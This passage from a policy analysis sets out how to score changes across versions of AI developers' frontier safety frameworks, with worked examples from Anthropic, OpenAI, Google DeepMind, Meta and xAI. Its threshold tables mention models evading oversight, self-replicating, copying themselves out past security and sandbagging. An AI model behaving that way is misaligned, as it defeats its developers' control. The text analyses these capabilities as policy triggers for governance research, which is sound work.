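Stelling and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every framework against the same 65 weighted criteria, however many promises it contains. Splitting one sentence into three therefore doesn't raise the score, and 57 additions would raise it only if they filled gaps that the criteria cover. The drawback is that a developer can remove a promise that matches no criterion without losing a point, which is why Zhu rejected a fixed rubric.

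For comparing two versions of one framework, the method in the last row of the table is a good compromise. The coder scores the old commitments in both versions, gives zero to those that disappeared, and reports the new ones separately, with their own count and average. For Meta, that would mean comparing scores for the 49 original commitments and reporting the 57 additions on a separate line. The result still depends on how the commitments are matched, but readers can see what happened to the old ones.

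### Why a changelog is not enough

Tracing a whole framework takes a lot of work. Re-scoring only the commitments on the developer's list of changes and carrying the other scores forward takes less, but it can miss changes because these lists are not always complete.

Zhu's check of the developers' own accounts found that they are not. Posts by employees in a personal capacity don't count as part of an account. Each material change falls into one of three groups:

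- Announced: someone who read only the account would learn of the change and its direction. Meta's changelog, for example, records that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- Partially announced: the account points to the commitment or its type but leaves out the direction or the substance. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" when it halved the frequency of its reviews.
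- Silent: the account does not identify the change even by type. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 omits the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.1 that list had one entry, cyber operations.

Zhu calls the share of material changes that an account does not identify the silent revision rate, and calculates it over the eight version pairs with a published account. The strict reading counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient reading does not:

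- strict rate = (118 silent + 134 partially announced) ÷ 392 material changes = 64%
- lenient rate = 118 silent ÷ 392 material changes = 30%

The strict rate is the share of changes a scorer would miss by updating only what the developer had clearly described. The lenient rate is the share a scorer would miss after also following up every vague pointer and comparing the passages concerned.

The rates depend on the unit being counted. Developers tend to describe changes by theme, so splitting one commitment into three turns one silent change into three. Zhu therefore recalculated the rates by section of the framework, counting a section as announced if the account identified any change in it. The strict rate was then 49% and the lenient rate 20%. A scorer who re-read only the sections with an announced change would skip about half of the sections that had changed. If a section counts as silent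 when more than half of its changes are silent, the rate is 58%.

Under the strict reading, changelogs also omit weakenings more often than strengthenings, so scores updated from changelogs would tend to be too high. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers know which changes they intended and describe them by theme, so they can easily overlook the individual commitments under each theme.

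Even a long account of a revision can leave out many changes. Anthropic's account of the change from version 2.2 to version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count, but it clearly identifies only 28 of the 86 material changes. It partially announces another 31 and omits 27. The changelog inside the policy has two sentences, one describing the update as a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to the announcement. Across the eight pairs, developers that published more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight pairs are too few to measure the relationship precisely.

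A redline is a copy of the new text with every edit marked, so it leaves nothing out. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. The redline for version 3.1 marks all five of the material changes that Zhu traced. Anthropic's prose about the same revision described two updates as minor, with no significant change to the substance, and mentioned some smaller edits for style and clarity. Without the redline, two of the five changes would have counted as silent under the strict reading.

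Even with a redline, the reader has to judge which edits are material and whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. In version 3.1, only nine of the fifteen marked edits contributed to the five material changes, and Anthropic doesn't state the direction of two of those changes anywhere. A redline of a full rewrite would mark almost every line, and the coder would still have to work out which new promise replaced which old one.

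### Legal duties to explain a revision

Two sets of rules already require developers to explain changes to their frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer that makes a "material modification", a term the Act does not define, to publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days. The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

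Neither rule requires a developer to list the commitments that changed. A developer can justify a revision with good reasons without specifying what it revised. Even the European duty to explain how the framework changed may require little detail. Microsoft's full changelog line on its reviews attributes their new cadence to regulatory obligations. That line covers both how the reviews changed and why, but a reader would not learn from it that they had become half as frequent.

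The strict silent rate was 60% over the three version pairs that developers completed before the Californian Act took effect, and 67% over the five completed since. These samples are too small to show an effect of the Act in either direction, but they give no sign that the duty to justify has made revisions easier to follow.

Zhu instead proposes an enumeration duty, which would require developers to list each material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy the duty. Accepting a redline seems too generous given what it leaves out, and Zhu acknowledges that developers might mark every edit without flagging the important ones.

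The duty would also leave the matching to the developer. In October 2024 Anthropic's position was that its core commitment had not changed, so a list it drew up in good faith would presumably have omitted the pause clause. Scorers would still have to trace the commitments themselves and use the developer's list to check their work. To do this they need both the old and new texts, and a changelog can't replace the old one. Anthropic publishes an itemised changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document, but has withdrawn the three earlier versions that the entries describe.

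## Thresholds that are renamed or redefined

A threshold determines when a developer's promises take effect. Coders can match old and new thresholds by label, pairing "High" with "High", or by content, meaning the model capabilities that trigger the threshold and the actions the developer must then take. The two methods can give different scores because developers sometimes change only the label or only the content.

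### A new name for the same threshold

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) listed two of them under "Deceptive Alignment", the company's term for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of control. Version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines this level in the same words but lists it under "Misalignment". A coder who searched for the old heading would record two removed thresholds and two new ones.

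The heading has since changed again. Google DeepMind now groups misalignment with the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### The same name for a different threshold

Coders are more likely to overlook a changed definition when the label stays the same, since nothing prompts them to compare the two versions. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached Cyber uplift level 1 if it cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 keeps the level's name but drops the tenfold figure, instead requiring that the model give attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

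Google DeepMind changed both the name and the definition of its AI research threshold.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1 | ML R&D acceleration level 1 |
| Evidence | The model can speed up AI development, or has done so | The model has done so |
| Size of the effect | Substantial, with "2x" as an example | Substantial |
| Baseline | Rates of progress in 2020–2024 | "Historical rates" |

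Dropping "can" matters as much as dropping the numbers, because under version 3.0 a model that could speed up AI research would not reach the threshold until someone had used it to do so. Google DeepMind partly explains this elsewhere in the document by saying that it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge how close a model is to the threshold from its own progress.

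Google DeepMind (2025) described its level definitions as "sharpened" in the post announcing version 3.0. The word could be accurate if it means narrowing a definition to the most serious cases, but most readers would expect a sharper threshold to be more exact. Zhu codes the change as weakened and only partially announced.

The code does not fit easily with Zhu's own rule that items introduced by "e.g." are only illustrations, because "2x" was introduced that way. But the definition included both the 2020–2024 baseline and the word "can", and losing either is enough to make the change material. "2x" was also arguably more than an illustration, because it was the only indication of what "substantially" meant.

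### Merged and dropped levels

Version 2.0 had a second cyber threshold, Cyber autonomy level 1, for models that drastically reduced the cost of complete attacks on organisations with weak security. Version 3.0 has only the uplift level, which concerns high-impact attacks. A model that automated cheap attacks on poorly defended small firms would have reached a threshold under version 2.0, but would reach one under version 3.0 only if the attacks added up to harm at severe scale. A coder who matches the uplift level to the version 2.0 level of the same name and treats the merger as an editorial change will miss this loss of coverage.

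Counting thresholds would not reveal it either. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the same revision, so both versions have seven.

### The same threshold with a different consequence

Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models is the clearest example of a changed consequence, but the two headings make the change look larger than it is. Version 1.1 also required Meta to implement mitigations to reduce such a model's risk to moderate, which suggests that Meta might eventually have released it. Version 2 also requires evidence that the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu codes the change as weakened and flags its direction as mixed.

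Meta had also changed the trigger a year earlier without updating the version number. In the March 2025 copy of version 1.1, the promise not to release depends on uplift towards "a threat scenario" rather than "a catastrophic outcome". Zhu considers this change material. A coder therefore needs to know which copy of version 1.1 the old wording of the consequence came from.

The mitigation for Google DeepMind's Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 also changed. The table in version 2.0 calls for a system that monitors the model's written reasoning in high-stakes deployments. In version 3.0, such monitoring "may be applied", and only in internal deployments. A coder who compared only the tables would overstate the drop in commitment strength, because the main text of version 2.0 already used the phrase "may be applied".

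Other changes in the same revision affected several thresholds at once. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that its response to a dangerous model might include putting deployment or development on hold. Version 3.0 omits this statement but extends the review of safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach an AI research threshold, so the consequences became weaker in one respect and stronger in another.

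### Building a concordance

A concordance is a table that links old labels to new ones by what triggers each threshold and what follows from it. It can be built in five steps:

1. Split each threshold into separate triggers. Developers often join several abilities with "or", and a model needs only one of them.
2. For each old trigger, imagine a model that only just meets it, and find the new trigger that this model would meet.
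3. Repeat the exercise from the new triggers back to the old ones, to find any additions.
4. Mark each new trigger as the same, lower, higher or unclear. A lower trigger is one that a less capable model would meet, so the developer's promises take effect earlier. Where nothing matches, write "none" and resist filling the cell with the nearest label.
5. Compare the consequences in a separate table, because developers can change them independently of the triggers.

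OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a good test because the company changed the categories, levels, triggers and consequences in one revision. The Beta version had four categories with four levels each, from Low to Critical. Version 2 (2025) has three Tracked Categories with two levels each, High and Critical. The eight Low and Medium levels in the Beta therefore have no counterpart in Version 2. The other eight Beta levels contain fifteen triggers.

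In the table below, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Beta level | Beta trigger: the model can... | Version 2 level | Version 2 trigger: the model can... | New trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Develop demonstrations of high-value exploits against hardened targets, unaided | Cybersecurity, High | Automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | Probably lower |
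| Cybersecurity, High | Carry out a whole operation unaided when given a detailed strategy | Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits across all software projects | Cybersecurity, Critical | Develop them in many hardened, critical systems | Lower |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Devise and execute novel attacks from a general goal | Cybersecurity, Critical | Do the same | Same |
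| CBRN, High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat | None, unless the threat is highly dangerous | None | None |
| CBRN, High | Enable someone with basic training to create a threat | Biological and Chemical, High | Enable a novice to create a known threat | Similar |
| CBRN, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Biological and Chemical, Critical | Do the same | Same |
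| CBRN, Critical | Enable anyone to create a known threat | Biological and Chemical, High | Enable a novice to create a known threat | Similar, but one level down |
| CBRN, Critical | Complete the production of a regulated or novel threat unaided | Biological and Chemical, Critical | Do the same for biological threats | Narrower |
| Persuasion, High | Be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | None | None | None |
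| Persuasion, Critical | Persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest | None | None | None |
| Model autonomy, High | Do open-ended engineering that is a significant step towards self-improvement | AI Self-improvement, High | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Unclear |
| Model autonomy, Critical | Survive and replicate with minimal instruction | None (now a Research Category) | None | None |
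| Model autonomy, Critical | Copy itself out past current security | None | None | None |
| Model autonomy, Critical | Do AI research fully autonomously | AI Self-improvement, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Probably higher |

Research Categories are areas that OpenAI studies but has not given a High or Critical level. The nuclear and radiological parts of the CBRN rows moved to one of these categories. Two other Research Categories, Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and Undermining Safeguards, have no category of their own in the Beta version.

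Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no persuasion category, but it keeps parts of the content under other labels. In the Beta version, OpenAI tested for deception and social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) as part of persuasion. Version 2 puts deception under Undermining Safeguards and social engineering under Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that persuasion is not even a Research Category, which is true of the label but not of all the content.

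OpenAI's revised framework has no counterpart to the central danger in the old persuasion category, a model that could sway elections. OpenAI explains that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now handles the risk outside the framework, through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them.

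The consequences need their own table.

| | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High: security | Harden security by the time a model reaches this level | Require security controls that meet a detailed High standard |
| High: release | Don't deploy until mitigations bring the risk score down to Medium | Don't deploy until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| High: large-scale internal use | None | For cybersecurity, require safeguards against a misaligned model |
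| Critical: development | Continue only if mitigations bring the score down to High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Critical: alignment | Have dependable evidence that the model won't start critical-risk tasks uninstructed | None specific to this level; a report on misalignment safeguards is a potential response at both levels |
| Weaker safeguards at a competitor | None | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, under three conditions |

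OpenAI wrote in its change log that it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it presented the revision as a streamlining to two clear thresholds. The change log's explanation is only partly right, because although reaching Medium triggered nothing, OpenAI had to reduce a more dangerous model's risk to Medium before release. The framework now requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without defining a level.

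The consequences of reaching the Critical threshold are harder to rank. "Halt" is stronger than any wording in the Beta rule, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI writes a standard, whereas the Beta rule depended on a measured score. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. A coder should record this change as mixed.

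### Why labels and content give different scores

Suppose a coder scores version 2 by the share of the Beta version's eight High and Critical levels that survive in it. Matching exact labels finds only the two cybersecurity levels, for a score of 25%. Matching by content also finds counterparts for the two CBRN levels and the two autonomy levels, which raises the score to 75%. If the coder matches by content but counts triggers instead of levels, the score is 67%, because ten of the fifteen triggers have a counterpart at High or Critical.

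The label coder would also record four new commitments, two for the Biological and Chemical levels and two for the AI Self-improvement levels, while the content coder would record none of these levels as new.

Matching by label can also hide changes. The label coder would mark Critical cybersecurity as retained because its category and level kept their names. The content coder would notice that the zero-day trigger now requires exploits in many critical systems instead of all software, and mark it as strengthened. For Google DeepMind, the label coder would mark Cyber uplift level 1 as retained and miss the removal of the tenfold figure.

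Content matching is therefore the better basis for comparing versions, but it takes more judgement. Careful coders could disagree about rows marked "unclear", so a published concordance should include the wording behind each match. Analysts can then calculate the score twice, first treating every unclear row as unchanged and then treating them all as weakened, and compare the results.

### Thresholds that become vaguer but lower

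The change to OpenAI's zero-day trigger is also an example of the hardest kind to score, because the new wording is vaguer but easier to meet. The Beta wording, "all software projects", is a clear standard that a model could hardly ever meet. Under the new wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", OpenAI has to decide how many systems are enough and which are critical. But any model that met the old trigger would also meet the new one, so OpenAI's duties begin earlier. OpenAI placed its Astra model at this level in September 2026. Under the Beta wording, it could have argued that a model able to exploit many systems, but not all, had not met the trigger.

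Zhu's six dimensions of material change don't include precision, but Zhu's calibration examples treat a loss of specificity as a weakening. If a coder counts the vaguer wording as weakening and the lower threshold as strengthening, the zero-day change is mixed, and under Zhu's rule it counts as weakened. That seems the wrong result for a change that makes the developer act sooner.

Scorers would do better to record a threshold's height (how capable a model must be to meet it) separately from its precision, and to check whether a model that met the old threshold could fall short of the new one under some reasonable reading. If so, the threshold should count as weakened, because the developer can now decide that its duties haven't begun. Otherwise, the threshold is at least as strong as before, and any loss of precision belongs in a note.

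Google DeepMind's AI research threshold fails this test. Take the average pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 as 1, so that the old example of "2x" means a pace of 2. If "historical rates" still means 2020–2024 and a 50% increase is "substantial", the threshold falls to 1.5. If the baseline now includes later years, which raise its average to 1.5, and "substantial" still means double, the threshold rises to 3. The company can choose either reading. The new threshold also requires that someone has already used the model to speed up research, so a model can fall short because no one has done so.

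In version 2.0, Google DeepMind's CBRN level applied to models that significantly helped "low-resourced" actors towards a mass casualty event. Version 3.0 covers "low to medium resourced" actors, a broader group, but replaces the mass casualty event with additional expected harm at severe scale. The threshold is lower if "severe scale" includes every mass casualty event. Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe scale, so a cautious coder would mark the direction of the change as unclear.

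### When the old number was a bad one

Zhu observes that developers have repeatedly removed numbers from their triggers and thresholds. Naver, for example, dropped a rule that required an early assessment once a model's performance had increased sixfold. The Beta version of OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but version 2 has no such figure.

Developers' published accounts of their revisions often leave unclear whether a threshold was renamed or redefined. Zhu found 60 material changes to triggers and thresholds in revisions with a published account. The accounts announced about 42% of these changes only partially.

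Developers can reply that the old thresholds were badly calibrated, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI described its Beta thresholds as "speculative" when it published them. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that it had chosen its levels to be conservative and that it wasn't clear how far they would translate into real harm. If a threshold is set too low, the developer spends effort on models that aren't dangerous, so raising it could be a reasonable correction.

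xAI's old limit was generous in the other direction. Until June 2026, its criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of honesty. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed. xAI had planned to add limits for other tests, but instead replaced the number with a general criterion that it applies to every risk it identifies, with a "margin of security". The new rule covers more risks, and the old one offered little protection. Zhu codes the change as weakened and found no published account of it, so xAI's reasons are unknown.

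Poor calibration justifies changing a threshold's number but not removing it. OpenAI replaced the full autonomy trigger for AI research with one that includes a measurable speed, making progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It also dropped Medium as the target for safeguards, calling its practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". It now sets a separate measure of effectiveness for each safeguard. In both cases a coder can compare the old standard with its replacement.

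xAI's old limit was a poor standard, but it was binding in the sense that someone who ran the test could show that the company had broken it. Nobody outside xAI can easily show that a model fails the new criterion. The commitment's strength score should therefore fall even if the model is no more dangerous, and any reason the developer gives for dropping the number should appear beside the score.

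## Provisions moved to companion or unpublished documents

When a provision is missing from the new version of a framework, the coder has to find out whether the developer dropped it, moved it to another published document or kept it in an unpublished one. Each possibility implies a different strength of commitment, but a coder who reads only the framework can't tell them apart.

| What the developer did | What an outsider can find | Example |
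|---|---|---|
| Removed the provision | Nothing | Anthropic's promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a last-resort security measure |
| Moved it to a public companion document | The provision, perhaps reworded, under another title | Anthropic's security audits |
| Moved it to a non-binding section | Similar wording, addressed to the whole industry | Anthropic's recommendations for industry-wide safety |
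| Redacted it | A marked gap or a shorter text | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company publishes in redacted form |
| Kept it in a text that only a regulator or the company sees | Nothing, or a mention of the other text | The full framework behind OpenAI's public summary for the European Union |

Zhu counts a provision as relocated whether it moved to a companion document or to a non-binding section. These moves should be scored differently for strength, because a companion document can still bind the developer and a recommendation doesn't. For example, version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself commits only to advising policymakers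 and to applying protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 ones to more kinds of use. The recommended security level therefore doesn't count as a commitment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. That is a good reason for a developer to move a provision, but the resulting recommendation isn't binding, so the score should still fall.

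### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the new document would be its compliance framework for the Act and other rules, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy.

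The two documents cover different risks. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), the policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation.

The score for cyber commitments can depend on which documents a coder reads. Version 3.0 dropped the list that had included cyber operations, so a coder who read only the policy would conclude that Anthropic had stopped making promises about cyber capabilities in February 2026. A coder who also read the compliance framework would find the tiered system for assessing them that Anthropic had published two months earlier.

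The compliance framework has had four versions. The latest includes a changelog describing all four, but the framework's portal no longer hosted the first three when Zhu collected the documents.

| Version | Date | Changes listed in the changelog | Text on the portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 Dec 2025 | Initial version | Withdrawn |
| 1.1 | 2 Mar 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four risk categories; early tiers for harmful manipulation | Withdrawn |
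| 1.2 | 8 Jun 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons; minor changes of terminology | Withdrawn |
| 2 | 24 Jul 2026 | Threshold for automated research aligned with version 3.4 of the policy; minor corrections | Available |

The changelog records that Anthropic revised its tiers in March, but not whether it raised or lowered them. Nobody can find out by comparing versions, because the old texts are gone. Other sources support one entry, since harmful manipulation is missing from Anthropic's December announcement but appears in its July summary. For the other changes, outsiders have only the company's description.

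In the December announcement, Anthropic wrote that the Act "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Outsiders can't check whether commitments were dropped from a document if its earlier versions are missing. By contrast, Anthropic promised in the policy to keep past versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap online.

### What happened to the security audits

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had a detailed provision on security audits. Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security programme and for sharing the findings with management. It expected the audits to include:

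- independent validation of its threat modelling and risk assessments
- checks on a sample of controls to see whether they worked
- regular, broad tests by well-known outside experts, who would try to break in

Version 3.0 has no such provision. Section 3 of the compliance framework states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed" and mentions penetration testing, outside risk assessments and rehearsals of security incidents.

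The first coding pass recorded the audit provision as removed. Zhu changed the code to relocated after all three re-runs matched the provision to the passage in the compliance framework. Zhu also codes the move as silent, because Anthropic's account of version 3.0 doesn't connect the audits with the compliance framework.

The provision itself also changed, which the code "relocated" doesn't show. The old wording was a promise to make plans, with expectations about their content. The new wording describes a standing practice, which is the strongest level in Zhu's ranking, but it leaves out the validation of threat modelling, the checks on a sample of controls and the reports to management. If the passages had appeared in successive versions of one document, the change would have counted as a weakening under Zhu's rule for mixed changes.

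The date of the move is also uncertain. Anthropic removed the audit provision from the policy in February 2026, but Zhu's passage comes from the July version of the compliance framework. No changelog entry mentions section 3, so the passage probably dates from December 2025. In that case, both documents had audit provisions for two months before Anthropic deleted the more detailed one from the policy. Only the withdrawn texts could confirm this.

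Only eight of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in Zhu's data are relocations. Under the strict reading, six of the eight were silent. Zhu may have missed some relocations, because a coder can identify a move to another document only if they have that document. Of the nine companion documents in Zhu's corpus, eight are Anthropic's and one is OpenAI's. If Meta or Microsoft had moved a commitment to another page of its website, Zhu's method would probably have recorded it as removed.

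### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. The company names it as its framework under the Californian Act. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, it is the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it, and OpenAI described the new document as applying relevant parts of the older one to specific legal duties.

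Since May 2026, OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the document that the Act covers. This bears on whether the company could be fined for breaching the Preparedness Framework, though a court might not treat the naming as decisive. OpenAI's firmest promise about development, to halt it for a model at the Critical level, appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework has no explicit counterpart. Under it, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

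In the Frontier Governance Framework, the upper two tiers for cyber threats and for biological and chemical threats largely repeat the High and Critical definitions of the Preparedness Framework. The new document adds three tiers for loss of control, based partly on whether a model can evade monitoring. OpenAI had previously covered some of this under Research Categories, which had no levels. It calls most of the new tiers exploratory and warns that they may change substantially.

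The new document also lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a risk category. It therefore partly brings back persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but it sets no thresholds. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better response to many of these risks than testing before release.

Zhu didn't consult the new document when coding the 2025 revision, because the document appeared thirteen months later. That choice seems right. In between, neither of OpenAI's two frameworks covered election interference as a risk category, so the category was removed and later partly replaced. A coder should count a provision as relocated only if the companion document was already public or came out with the revision.

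The Frontier Governance Framework also refers to documents it doesn't reproduce. OpenAI promises there to investigate and remedy safety incidents "as appropriate according to the procedures described in" its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A coder can score the promise to have such a plan, but its strength depends on procedures that the published document only outlines.

### What the law allows developers to withhold

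California's Act allows large developers to make redactions to their published frameworks that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, so a coder can usually see that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

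Under the European Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the full framework, but the developer has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may omit anything from the summary that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a provision missing from the summary is also missing from the full text.

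Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports, which don't apply to the policy itself, show how a developer could make redactions easier to assess. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public version, and it aims to justify each one briefly. It also has to commission an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and the redactions prevent readers from judging whether they agree with its conclusions. The reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable.

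Developers could extend this arrangement to frameworks by letting an outside coder score the hidden provisions and publish only the scores.

### How the scope rule decides the result

A scope rule specifies which documents coders read. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so a provision that a developer has moved to another document counts as absent. For example, seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on the involvement of internal auditors. Those scores describe the frameworks and don't show that the seven companies have no internal auditors.

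Suppose a framework has ten equally weighted criteria with an average score of 50%. The developer moves the provisions behind two of them, each scored at 75%, unchanged into a public companion document. A coder who reads only the framework scores those two criteria at zero and gives the framework 35%. A coder who also reads the companion document gives 50%. If the developer had weakened the two provisions to 50% while moving them, the second coder would give 45%, and the first would still give 35%.

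Researchers could reasonably choose any of three scope rules for the companies with two frameworks.

| Scope rule | Documents for Anthropic | Documents for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy only | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |
| Main policy and public companion documents | Also the Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025 | Also the Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026 |
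| Only the document named for the Californian Act | Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026 |

Under the first rule, OpenAI's score can't have changed since April 2025 unless the codebook or coders changed. Under the second, it could have changed in May 2026. The third gives no score for 2023 or 2024.

Scoring only the main policy makes the series easy to reproduce, because everyone agrees on what to read. It also keeps attention on the document the developer presents as its safety policy. But a score can then fall because a company reorganised its documents to satisfy a new law.

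Scoring companion documents along with the framework prevents a false drop when a provision moves to one of them, but it can also inflate scores. If coders credit the strongest passage they find for each criterion, adding a document can raise a score but never lower it. A developer could then gain points by publishing more text, even if the new document contained a weaker version of an old promise. The codebook therefore needs a rule for conflicting passages, such as using the document that the developer says takes precedence, or giving the lower score if the developer doesn't say.

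The wider rule also depends on companion documents remaining available. To score Anthropic as of March 2026 under this rule, a coder would need version 1.1 of the compliance framework, which is no longer on the portal. Researchers using this rule should save each companion document when it appears.

The best solution is to publish two series, one for the main policies alone and one that also includes public companion documents, each with the same inclusion rule in every wave. SaferAI's 2024 wave had a wider scope than its 2025 wave, so scores can differ between the two solely because of the choice of documents.

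### Unseen provisions as missing data

No scope rule helps if the developer moves the two provisions into an unpublished annex. Each has some strength, but the coder can't observe it, so the provisions are missing data. The table applies four common ways of handling them to the ten-criterion example and to a variant in which the two hidden provisions had scored 25% instead of 75%. In both cases, the old total was 50% and the developer left the other eight provisions unchanged.

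| Treatment | Score for each hidden criterion | Total if the two had scored 75% | Total if the two had scored 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as absent | 0% | 35% | 45% |
| Carry forward | Its last public score | 50% | 50% |
| Drop from the average | None | 43.75% | 56.25% |
| Give a range | Anything from 0% to 100% | 35% to 55% | 45% to 65% |

The case for scoring unpublished provisions as absent is that customers and journalists can't hold a developer to a promise they have never read, or notice if the developer rewrites it. A score of zero also gives developers a reason to publish.

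A promise can be binding without being public. Either party to a confidential contract can enforce it, and the AI Office can similarly compare a developer's conduct with the full framework it received. Some secrecy is also sensible, since a detailed description of how a company detects misuse could help people avoid detection. Giving these provisions a score of zero would penalise a developer for protecting its safeguards.

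Zero is the correct value if the score measures public accountability, and the published score should be labeled that way. But zero is too low as an estimate of how firmly the developer has bound itself whenever the unpublished text contains any promise.

Carrying the old score forward makes sense if there is evidence that the developer moved the text unchanged, such as confirmation from a regulator or an outside reviewer. Without such evidence, the coder is assuming that the commitment's strength has not changed, which is what the comparison is meant to test. Anthropic's audit provision lost several details between one public document and another, and outsiders have even less chance of noticing such losses when a provision moves to a private document. The assumption of no change also becomes less plausible with each revision. Statisticians who analyse medical trials have the same problem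 when patients drop out, and many advise against carrying the last observation forward by default.

Dropping the hidden criteria spares the coder from guessing, but it is mathematically the same as giving each hidden provision the average score of the visible ones, which is 43.75% in the main example. In the variant, where the developer hid its two weakest provisions, dropping them raises the total from 50% to 56.25%. Under this rule, developers can therefore raise their scores by hiding provisions that score badly.

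Dropping the two criteria from both waves solves part of this problem. In the main example, the eight visible criteria average 43.75% before and after the move, so the measured change is zero. That is correct for those eight, but it leaves out the two provisions that readers may most want to know about. If developers hide more provisions with each revision, the comparison will also rest on fewer criteria each time.

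Only a range requires no assumption about the hidden text. Its width equals the combined weight of the hidden criteria, here 20 points. The range is 35% to 55%, which includes the old score of 50%, so the coder can't say whether the framework became stronger or weaker.

A range can still show whether a framework became weaker or stronger if the visible text changes enough. If the eight visible provisions had each lost ten points as well, their scores would add up to 270 and the range would be 27% to 47%. The framework would then have become weaker even if both hidden provisions had perfect scores.

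Researchers can narrow the range with explicit assumptions. One is that a hidden provision is no stronger than its last public version, which lowers the top of the range from 55% to 50%. Zhu found that developers leave weakenings out of their accounts more often than strengthenings. This gives the assumption some support, because a developer that had strengthened a promise would usually want people to know. The assumption is least safe for security provisions, because a company that had improved its defences might have good reason to keep the details private.

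All of these treatments except counting the provision as absent require some sign that a hidden text exists, such as a marked redaction or a reference to an annex. Without such a sign, the coder should record the provision as "removed from the public text" and count it as absent. A developer that has only moved the provision can correct the record by naming the document that now contains it.

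## Codebooks revised between scoring waves

When researchers change the coding rules between scoring waves, every score may shift at once, including those of developers that have not changed their frameworks.

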